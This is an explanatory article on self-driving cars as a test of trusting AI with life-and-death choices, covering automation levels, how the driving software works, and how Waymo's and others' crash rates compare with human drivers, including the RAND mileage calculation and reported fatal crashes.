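# Self-driving cars as a test of whether AI can be trusted with life-and-death choices

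## What is a self-driving car, and what does it test?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computers do some or all of the driving. The term covers both ordinary cars that can steer and brake while the owner keeps watch and taxis that drive through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. The two have little in common when it comes to safety. Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, began as a project inside Google in 2009 and opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. As of the end of 2026, several companies together run thousands of these taxis, and people who argue about whether AI can be trusted with human lives often cite them as evidence.

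### Who does the driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the machine and the person split the work.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches at all times, ready to take over at any moment |
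| 3 | Does all of the driving in stated conditions | Sits in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Does all of the driving in stated conditions, and stops the car safely if something fails | Nothing, and need not be there |
| 5 | Does all of the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

Most people who have tried automation have tried Level 2, or supervised automation, which General Motors sells as Super Cruise and Ford as BlueCruise. According to the IIHS, Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist. Cars at Level 3 and above have what engineers call an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within the stated conditions. A driverless car is one that an ADS drives at Level 4, with no human driver or safety operator on board.

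A system's level depends on how much of the driving its maker has taken on, not on how well the system drives, so a Level 4 system that drives badly is still Level 4.

At Level 2, safety depends on the software and the driver together. When the software makes an error, a person who has had nothing to do for forty minutes must notice and correct it within a second or two. The IIHS points to two weaknesses on the human side: monotony wears down attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much. Better software does not necessarily help with either. A driver whose system errs once an hour stays alert, but one whose system errs once a year is tempted to look at a phone and is likely to miss the error when it happens.

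Removing the person solves that problem but also takes away the protection they provided. A Level 4 system has to handle whatever it encounters, or detect that it can't and stop somewhere safe. Even stopping can go wrong. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) mentions Waymo cars that halted at intersections during a power outage.

So miles at the two levels are evidence about different things. A million supervised miles without a crash might reflect good software or attentive humans, and a crash count cannot show which. This is why Waymo reports "rider-only" miles, driven with no human driver in the car, which totaled 271.3 million through June 2026. Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether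 the total included supervised driving. If it does, it cannot be used to judge how the cars perform without human supervision.

### One moment of driving

Suppose a driverless car is driving down a residential street at 25 miles an hour. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb ahead, and a child is about to step out from behind it.

A self-driving car first has to sense its surroundings. Cameras record colour and shape, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, use lidar, but Tesla does not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*. The software combines the readings, in many designs with a detailed map, to determine where the car is and what is around it.

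Next, the car has to recognise what its sensors have detected. It uses a neural network, which is software that learns from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal weights, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. The network turns the sensor readings into a list of objects: a stationary van and, at its edge, a small shape that is probably a pedestrian. The network expresses these identifications as probabilities.

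The software then predicts several possible futures for each object and estimates how likely each one is. The child may stay put, walk along the kerb or run into the road.

Planning compares the paths that the car could take in light of those futures. A common method gives each outcome a cost, multiplies it by its probability and picks the path with the lowest total. Say that the designers set the cost of hitting the child at 1,000, and the cost of slowing to a crawl, which here rules out a collision, at 2 for the delay. If *p* is the probability that the child runs out, holding speed has an expected cost of 1,000*p*, and slowing down is the better plan whenever *p* is above 0.2%. At an estimate of 5% the comparison is 50 against 2, and the car slows. But if the prediction network puts the chance at 0.1% for a child who in truth runs out one time in twenty, the comparison is 1 against 2 and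 the car holds its speed. The planning was correct on its own terms. The fault lay upstream, in a learned estimate that no engineer ever wrote down. (Real planners weigh many more terms than this.)

Last, the software sends commands to the brakes and the steering, and the whole cycle starts again, many times a second.

A self-driving car can start braking sooner than a human driver. At 25 miles an hour a car covers 11.2 metres a second, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared stops it in about 9 metres. With a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes take effect, the total is about 12 metres. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 26. If a child appears 20 metres ahead, the self-driving car stops well short of the child, while the human driver's car reaches the child at about 20 miles an hour. The delays are round figures for illustration, but with other choices a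 faster reaction would still shorten the stopping distance, and slow recognition could still cancel the benefit. In this example, if the car's network needs another 1.2 seconds to identify the child as a pedestrian, the car brakes no sooner than the human driver.

Some companies combine these steps. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" that it trains on video of human driving, according to the Reuters report *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* in The Straits Times. In the pure form of this design, the network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. It doesn't have to produce a separate probability for the child that an engineer could inspect and correct.

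Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, argues that imitating human drivers also has a ceiling. In its quarterly results filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), management says that learning from human data builds basic skill, but that only reinforcement learning, in which the software practises in simulation and adjusts itself according to the results, can take a system further. Pony.ai says this will deal with the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. The company is making this case to its investors, and the approach depends on the simulator containing the right rare situations. Simulators can at least produce a large volume of driving, according to Baidu, which runs the largest robotaxi service in China. It says its simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, which it equates with about three years of road testing by a car with a safety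 driver.

A self-driving system also includes people outside the car. Companies that run driverless cars employ staff who respond to the cars' requests for help from a distance without driving them, which the industry calls remote assistance. Some companies also let remote staff take control, so an empty driver's seat doesn't always mean that software alone is driving. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) explains that Tesla's safety report covers collisions that happened while a remote operator had taken control of the car.

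### The conditions attached

The "stated conditions" in the table are called the operational design domain. They are the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions in which an ADS is meant to work. The maker chooses them and can set them narrowly. In Las Vegas, Zoox serves the hotels on the main avenue, the centre and the arts district, according to Infobae's *Uber permite pedir robotaxis de Amazon en Las Vegas sin costo extra* (2026). Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, is not allowed to drive late at night. When Tesla moved its closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m., Elon Musk said the remaining limit was due to the difficulty of seeing pets, or "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", according to the Los Angeles Times.

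A safety record applies only to the places and conditions in which the cars have driven. Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicles at UC Berkeley, told the same newspaper that they are likely safer than human drivers in most driving conditions, but he limited this claim to the places where they are allowed to operate today. Much of their driving has been in mild weather, so nobody can tell from the record how the same cars would do on an icy country road.

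The domain is easy to confuse with the service area on a company's app. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reported that Waymo's Los Angeles service area covers more than 210 square miles but excludes rides to or from the international airport. Waymo is still discussing access with airport officials, so the exclusion doesn't prove that the cars can't drive there. It is more dangerous to assume that every street in the service area is within the domain, because roadwork or flooding can take a street out of it overnight. The software then has to recognize that the conditions it was built for no longer hold. This is also a recognition problem, and it depends on the same learned components that the unusual conditions may already have misled.

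### Who runs driverless cars at the end of 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). It operates in 15 American cities, and in California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's figures in Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Tesla's service runs in eight cities in Texas and Florida, and in the San Francisco Bay Area with a safety supervisor on board, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Texas had 1,507 Tesla vehicles registered as automated vehicles on 17 November, compared with 1,321 from Waymo, though Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered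 car is not necessarily carrying riders. Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, serves the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas and has carried more than a million riders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In Santa Monica it carries only staff and their friends and families. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go competes with Pony.ai, WeRide and others. Baidu (2026) reports that Apollo Go has a "footprint" of 30 cities worldwide and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, with fully driverless service in places including Shenzhen and Dubai. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims to have 3,500 by the end of the year.

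These figures are not directly comparable. Baidu's 30 cities include London, where it is still testing, and its "autonomous" kilometres may include some driven with staff in the car. Tesla looks close to Waymo on the Texas register, but it reported only 3.1 million miles without a safety employee on board between 22 January and 18 October, a little over 1% of Waymo's rider-only total.

### What "trust" could mean

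Arguments about whether these cars deserve trust often go wrong because the two sides mean different things by the word.

Trustworthy can mean that, over many miles, the cars hurt fewer people than human drivers would have. Mileage and crash reports can settle this statistical claim, at least for the conditions the cars are designed to drive in. The evidence for Waymo is favourable, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile in the IIHS study.

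Trust can also mean confidence that the car will behave soundly in unfamiliar situations. Average performance on ordinary streets is weak evidence of how a car will handle edge cases, the rare situations that its designers did not prepare for or prepared for badly. A fleet can do well on average and still worry a regulator, as when California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 because the company's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Paoletto relays Waymo's statement that the incidents on Highway 101 involved no collision or injury, which is relevant to the first meaning of trust but not to this one.

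Trust can also mean that someone answers for the result. When a car injures a person, somebody has to explain what happened, pay, and face a penalty if it happens again. The Los Angeles Times noted that driverless cars in California have broken traffic rules without the penalties a human driver would face, though the state is changing that. When the federal regulator asked Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab's compliance with safety standards, Tesla's answers stayed confidential. No number of safe miles can create this kind of trust, because it depends on law and institutions.

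Society trusts human drivers almost entirely because they can cope with unfamiliar situations and be held responsible for what they do. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour and learns almost nothing about the candidate's chance of killing someone in the next fifty years. But a person who has never seen a mattress on a motorway will have a rough idea of what to do about it, and a person who drives recklessly can lose a licence, money or liberty. Driverless cars have good and improving statistics, but how well they handle unfamiliar situations and who is responsible for them are still in dispute.

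### Why the case attracts people who study AI safety

In *Cybercab Scale-up*, Paxton (2026) calls self-driving cars one of the first "real" robots that people will see, meaning machines that act in the physical world and do something most people thought of as a human skill. That visibility explains some of the interest in them, but the better reasons concern the kind of machine they are.

Much of a self-driving car's behaviour is learned. An engineer can usually find the faulty line when a conventional program fails, but there may be no such line when a trained network misjudges a child beside a van. Retraining the network on more examples can also change how it behaves in other situations. Modern AI generally has the same problem, but a mistake by a two-tonne car can kill someone.

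A self-driving car also operates in an open environment. A chess program only has to handle positions that the rules of chess allow, but no one can list everything that might appear on a street, so designers can't test the car against all of it. If they release the car and fix it later, as is usual with software, its mistakes in the meantime can kill people, often people who never agreed to take part.

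Finally, self-driving cars can be compared with a record of human driving. In the places and years that the IIHS studied, human drivers covered about 222 billion miles and Waymo's driverless cars about 50 million. Few other jobs that people now give to AI have such a large record of humans doing the same work in the same places. Researchers can use this record to calculate a human benchmark, a crash rate for human drivers adjusted for place and type of road, and test whether driverless cars do better.

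## Do driverless cars crash less than human drivers?

Waymo's cars crash far less than human drivers on the city streets where the company has run them. Nobody can yet say the same of any other company's cars. The size of the difference depends heavily on the human benchmark, and there is more than one reasonable way to build it.

Waymo's own comparison covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers on the same streets have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which would mean about 1,023 crashes over that distance. Its cars had 0.67 per million miles, or about 182 crashes. That is 841 fewer crashes, a reduction of 82%. The Los Angeles Times mistook the 841 for a number of people. Waymo counts every crash that hurt anyone, inside or outside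 its car, whoever caused it.

Nearly half of the avoided crashes are collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 404 and Waymo had 15. The reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes, where the benchmark predicts 169 and Waymo had 88.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Based on the company's percentages, human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes, while Waymo had only three, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. If crashes are independent rare events that follow a Poisson distribution, a count of three is compatible with a true average from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below 58, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. A few misclassified crashes would matter more. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a crash "unknown" when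 it can't get the report in time. Three more serious crashes among the unknowns would lower the reduction to 90%.

The figures for single cities are even weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers crashing at the benchmark rate would average only 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

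### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's injury-crash rate varies much less from city to city than the human rate does. Waymo's ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 65% improvement over human drivers in Los Angeles and a 90% improvement in San Francisco, but most of that gap comes from differences in the human rate.

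The company starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

Next, Waymo adjusts for where in each county its cars drive. For example, if human drivers in a city have five crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, they average 2.6 crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.1, the rate human drivers would average if they drove there as much. Waymo does this calculation over a grid of small map cells, weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drive there. In San Francisco, this kind of adjustment raises the human rate by 10% to 47%, depending on how severe the crashes are.

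Waymo then corrects for crashes that drivers don't report to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. NHTSA's estimate is national and may not fit every city. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 695 injury crashes instead of 1,023, and Waymo's improvement would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

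The last step is to use the same unit for robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has the same record as either of them, but it looks twice as dangerous if its rate is compared with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its robotaxis and human drivers. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out at 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

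Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. If a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a pole, the crash does not appear on Waymo's side of the comparison.

### The federal crash reports

Waymo's crash data come from reports filed under the Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA since 2021. The order applies if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and they are hard to use for measuring crash rates.

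Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report practically any contact, including minor bumps and scrapes that human drivers don't report to the police. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Waymo calculates that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

Raw counts are therefore nearly useless for comparing driverless cars with human drivers. According to the Los Angeles Times, Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six per million this year. Most of the crashes in the 2023 figure were bumps, so it isn't comparable to the roughly four police-reported crashes per million miles that human drivers have in the same cities. The fall since then is also hard to interpret, because NHTSA amended the order in June 2025 and brought the reporting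 thresholds closer to those for human drivers. Waymo (2025) incorporated the change into its data that September. Some of the apparent improvement may be due to companies no longer having to report minor scrapes.

### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS's figure of 68%, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) separated serious crashes from minor ones by hand. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of these happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes (in one, a parking gate arm came down on a car). Two more had accounts too incomplete to judge.

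For the remaining 736 crashes, the three researchers read the company's account and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. At least two of them had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. Only 159 crashes met this standard, even with the doubtful ones included, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

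Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Because the count is small, the reduction in the crash rate could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. The count is also strict on Waymo because it includes 39 "maybe" cases. Without them, the reduction would be 88%.

The results differ a lot between cities. Each expected count below is the human crash rate in that city multiplied by the miles Waymo drove there.

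| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 131 | 31 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 38 | 25 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 21 | 6 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 1.9 | 2 | +3% |

The Austin data don't support a conclusion either way, because one crash more or less would have changed the result completely. The cyclist data are also too sparse, since Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and human drivers would have had two or three. In Waymo's later and larger count, its cars had nine crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected from its benchmark.

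The study's judgements are independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage data and the companies wrote the crash reports.

### Why the San Francisco figures disagree

The IIHS researchers found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, and Waymo reports 90%. These figures could both be correct because they measure different things.

The 35% figure covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, including those that only damaged property, while the 90% figure covers crashes that injured someone. Teoh and colleagues also calculated injury crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.31 injury crashes per million miles, 76% lower than the 1.27 for human drivers. Most of the disagreement disappears when both estimates count injury crashes, though the 76% is based on only five Waymo crashes.

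The human benchmarks account for much of the rest. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes in San Francisco is 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and geography probably explains much of what remains. During the study period Waymo's cars drove roughly within the city of San Francisco, but the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urbanised area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Busy city streets have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so the IIHS benchmark understates how often human drivers crash on the streets where Waymo operates. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch, but they kept the wider area because its boundaries are standard and because narrowing the mileage figures to the county would have required additional assumptions.

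The official mileage estimate for the San Francisco area jumped from 8.2 billion miles in 2023 to 10.5 billion in 2024, which the researchers say could be a data error or a change in state reporting. The higher estimate lowers the calculated human crash rate. With the 2023 mileage, Waymo's advantage in 2024 would have been about 46% instead of 31%.

Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets where its cars drive, but its value depends on several corrections the company chose. Even in the comparison least favorable to Waymo, its current San Francisco injury rate of 0.67 is 47% lower than the uncorrected IIHS figure of 1.27 for the wider area. Waymo's cars therefore very likely crash less than human drivers in San Francisco, though the exact percentage is much less certain.

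### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive empty on their way to a passenger or a charger, and a crash then can't injure anyone inside. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. When the car was empty, 81% of crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was on board.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, tried to measure how much this matters, using federal reports from all operators. In that sample 28% of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66% of crashes in a national sample of human drivers. With only the occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the gap in how severe the crashes were. (Occupied trips may also differ from empty ones in route and time of day, which the calculation ignores.)

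This bias is real, but it can't explain all of Waymo's advantage. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. The IIHS comparison of all police-reportable crashes doesn't depend on injuries either. As a rough check, if carrying people raised Waymo's injury crashes in the same proportion as in Jang's sample, the count would rise from 182 to about 284, still 72% below the benchmark.

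Empty cars are also arguably a benefit, since they expose fewer people to harm. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, but note that robotaxis could cancel this benefit by adding traffic.

### Easy roads and mild weather

Waymo's published figures leave out freeways and snow, as critics often point out. The human benchmark leaves them out too, so the omission doesn't bias the comparison, but it does limit what the comparison covers. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' crashes happened on interstates and freeways. None of the five cities in Waymo's data gets much snow.

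The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers is imperfect even on ordinary streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving on slower streets, that explains some of their advantage. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers, which suggests that the cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher. Nobody has mileage data detailed enough to show how far these two effects cancel out.

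Insurers must set a price before a driverless fleet has any record in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, analyzed 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas using a standard insurance method that blends a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities. The weight on the city's own record is *w*/(*w* + *K*), where *w* is the amount of driving there and *K* is large when chance variation within a city is much greater than the real differences between cities. The weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46, so even in cities where Waymo already operates, an insurer should give more weight to the pooled average than to the local record. For a new city, the method uses only the average. Each software release may also change how the cars drive, which would make older miles weaker evidence about the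 current version.

### Drunk drivers in the average

The human benchmark is an average that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so it doesn't show whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo argues that the average measures what happens when its cars join existing traffic. It also points out that police records show which crashes involved alcohol, but nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk or sober, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for either group. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but they warn that a rate below the human one doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

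If impaired, distracted and reckless driving made up a tenth of all miles, it would have to cause 84% of all injury crashes for its removal to bring the human injury rate down to Waymo's. That is a very large share for a tenth of the miles, so comparing Waymo only with careful drivers would surely narrow the gap but looks unlikely to close it.

Another possible benchmark is people who drive for a living. Waymo says that no public data allow that comparison across a wide range of crash types. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) makes a narrower comparison for San Francisco, using data on Uber and other ride-hail drivers. Its results were less favorable to automation. Test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, and the driverless cars of Cruise, a company then owned by General Motors, crashed more often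 than Waymo's. But the driverless data were limited, since Waymo had reported only about a million miles in its pilot and Cruise about three quarters of a million in all. Ride-hail drivers are arguably a better benchmark than the human drivers Waymo chose, because they do the same job on the same streets. The comparison would be worth repeating now that Waymo has more than 80 million miles in the Bay Area.

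### Who writes the reports

Skeptics quoted by the Los Angeles Times warn that companies have an incentive to omit or misclassify incidents. Waymo answers that NHTSA can investigate and penalise incomplete reports. Cruise's history supports both points. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise failed to report the crash fully, and NHTSA imposed a consent order on it.

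The way companies describe crashes may be a bigger problem than outright concealment. Jang had a language model classify crashes from the companies' written accounts, then checked the results against the data fields in the same reports. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the written accounts. It also classified 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed as too minor to report to the police, nearly always because the account didn't mention the airbag.

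The IIHS researchers relied on the same accounts, though they took airbag deployments from the data fields. Under Jang's criteria, 26.8% of the same set of crashes were possibly reportable, compared with the IIHS researchers' 21.6%. If the IIHS count for Waymo is too low by the same proportion, it rises from 64 crashes to about 79, and the reduction is still 61%, down from 68%.

Insurance claims provide a check from outside the company, because they come from people who say they suffered damage. The reinsurer Swiss Re examined liability claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles and found nine for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers in the same areas would have generated roughly 75 and 25 claims over that distance, so Waymo's rates were 88% and 92% lower. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety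 equipment than the average car, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

Liability claims mainly measure harm for which Waymo might be to blame, because if a truck hits a stationary Waymo, the truck's insurer normally pays. They usefully complement Waymo's own count, which includes crashes regardless of fault. However, Swiss Re did the work together with Waymo, and two injury claims are a small number on which to base a percentage.

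### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

A crash count can't be turned into a crash rate without the number of miles driven. The Los Angeles Times counted 18 Zoox crashes in California so far in 2026. That is 18 crashes per million miles if the cars drove one million miles, but 1.8 if they drove ten million. Comparing the severity of reported crashes is also inconclusive. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported incidents possibly serious enough to involve the police, against 18% of Waymo's. Cruise's cars may have had worse crashes, or Cruise may have reported fewer of its minor ones.

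Because mileage data were missing, Jang examined whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. A smaller share of their crashes involve no other vehicle, and a smaller share involve one car turning across another's path. But a company's cars could have a better mix and still crash more often. Waymo also accounts for 79% of the driverless incidents in the comparison, even under the broader of Jang's two definitions, so the result is mostly another finding about Waymo.

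Tesla has published comparisons between its supervised system and human drivers. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) criticises such comparisons for using average human driving as the baseline instead of similar cars or similar drivers. A Tesla Mag headline reported that no one was hurt over the 3.1 million miles driven by Tesla's driverless service. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about ten injury crashes over that distance, so a true zero would be a promising start. The count would have to include every injury to anyone involved, however slight, because the benchmark does. By the same benchmark, human drivers would average only half a serious-injury crash over that distance, so a record of no serious injuries would not show that the driverless cars are safer.

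William Riggs, who directs a research programme on autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can say this of the industry as a whole.

Chinese operators are even harder to judge from American data, because the Standing General Order covers only American roads. To assess Baidu's safety, researchers would have to separate out the autonomous kilometres driven with nobody at the wheel, count crashes under a consistent rule, and compare the results with human drivers on the same streets in Shenzhen or Dubai. They couldn't use Waymo's American benchmark for that comparison, because even within California the benchmark's injury rate for human drivers is almost three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles.

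## How can a low death rate be shown before enough miles are driven?

Deaths are so rare per mile that not even Waymo has driven far enough to prove that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Companies have to rely partly on other evidence, such as simulations, track tests and written safety arguments. This evidence can show that a car is dangerous or make a low death rate plausible, but it doesn't measure the death rate.

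### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the American research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. It started from human drivers' record in 2013, when 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

Suppose a fleet has the same small chance *F* of a death in every mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − *F*, and its chance of getting through *n* miles is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. The longer the fleet goes without a death, the harder it is to believe that *F* is as high as the human rate. For 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far that human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering the same distance without a death:

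(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the fleet has to drive, without a death, about the distance over which human drivers would average three deaths.

That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record and asks only whether the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. Proving an improvement takes much longer. If *H* is the human death rate and *L* is the fleet's true rate, the distance is

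*n* = *L* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − *L*))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the distance the fleet must drive. Kalra and Paddock converted the distances into years of driving for a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour.

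| What the fleet has to show | Miles | Years for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than the human one, given no deaths at all | 275 million | 12.5 |
| Its own death rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| A death rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 518 |
| A death rate 5% below the human one | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 |

The estimate in the second row requires about 96 deaths, because fewer would make it too imprecise. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet could demonstrate a 20% improvement in 161 million miles.

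The years in the table are out of date, since Waymo has about 4,000 cars. If each averages 200 miles a day, they cover about 290 million miles a year and would need nearly 40 years for the 11 billion miles. The improvement may also be much larger than 20%. A fleet that truly had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have an 87% chance of proving itself safer than them within about 580 million miles. (The formula above is unreliable when it predicts only a handful of deaths, so this last figure comes from exact Poisson probabilities.)

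### Fatal crashes involving Waymo cars

Waymo has driven 271.3 million miles, just short of the 275 million in RAND's standard. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would average 2.96 deaths over Waymo's distance, so a record with no deaths would have almost met that standard.

The first fatal crash in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light. NBC Bay Area reported that an empty Waymo was among the six vehicles struck, and that a passenger in one of the others died.

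In September 2025 a motorcyclist died in a crash involving a Waymo car in Tempe, near Phoenix. Waymo reported to NHTSA that its car was signaling, slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian when the motorcycle hit its rear left corner. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*, another car was involved, and its driver fled before the police caught up.

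A pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026 after an SUV hit him and threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News (2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*). The data for the 271.3 million miles don't include this death because they stop in June and don't cover Dallas.

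Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted the same three fatal crashes and reported that Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them. The total may have changed since. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* reports that a truck hit a stationary Waymo in Phoenix in November 2026 and that one person suffered life-threatening injuries. Waymo said the truck was going over 80 mph on a 35 mph road.

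According to press reports, two fatal crashes occurred within Waymo's published miles. The table shows how much each death raises the upper bound, which is the death rate at which a fleet would have that few fatal crashes or fewer only 5% of the time. For two crashes, the expected number of fatal crashes, *m*, at that rate satisfies e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2) = 0.05. This gives *m* ≈ 6.3, and the upper bound is 6.3 divided by the miles driven.

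| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | Upper bound (95%) | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 711 million |

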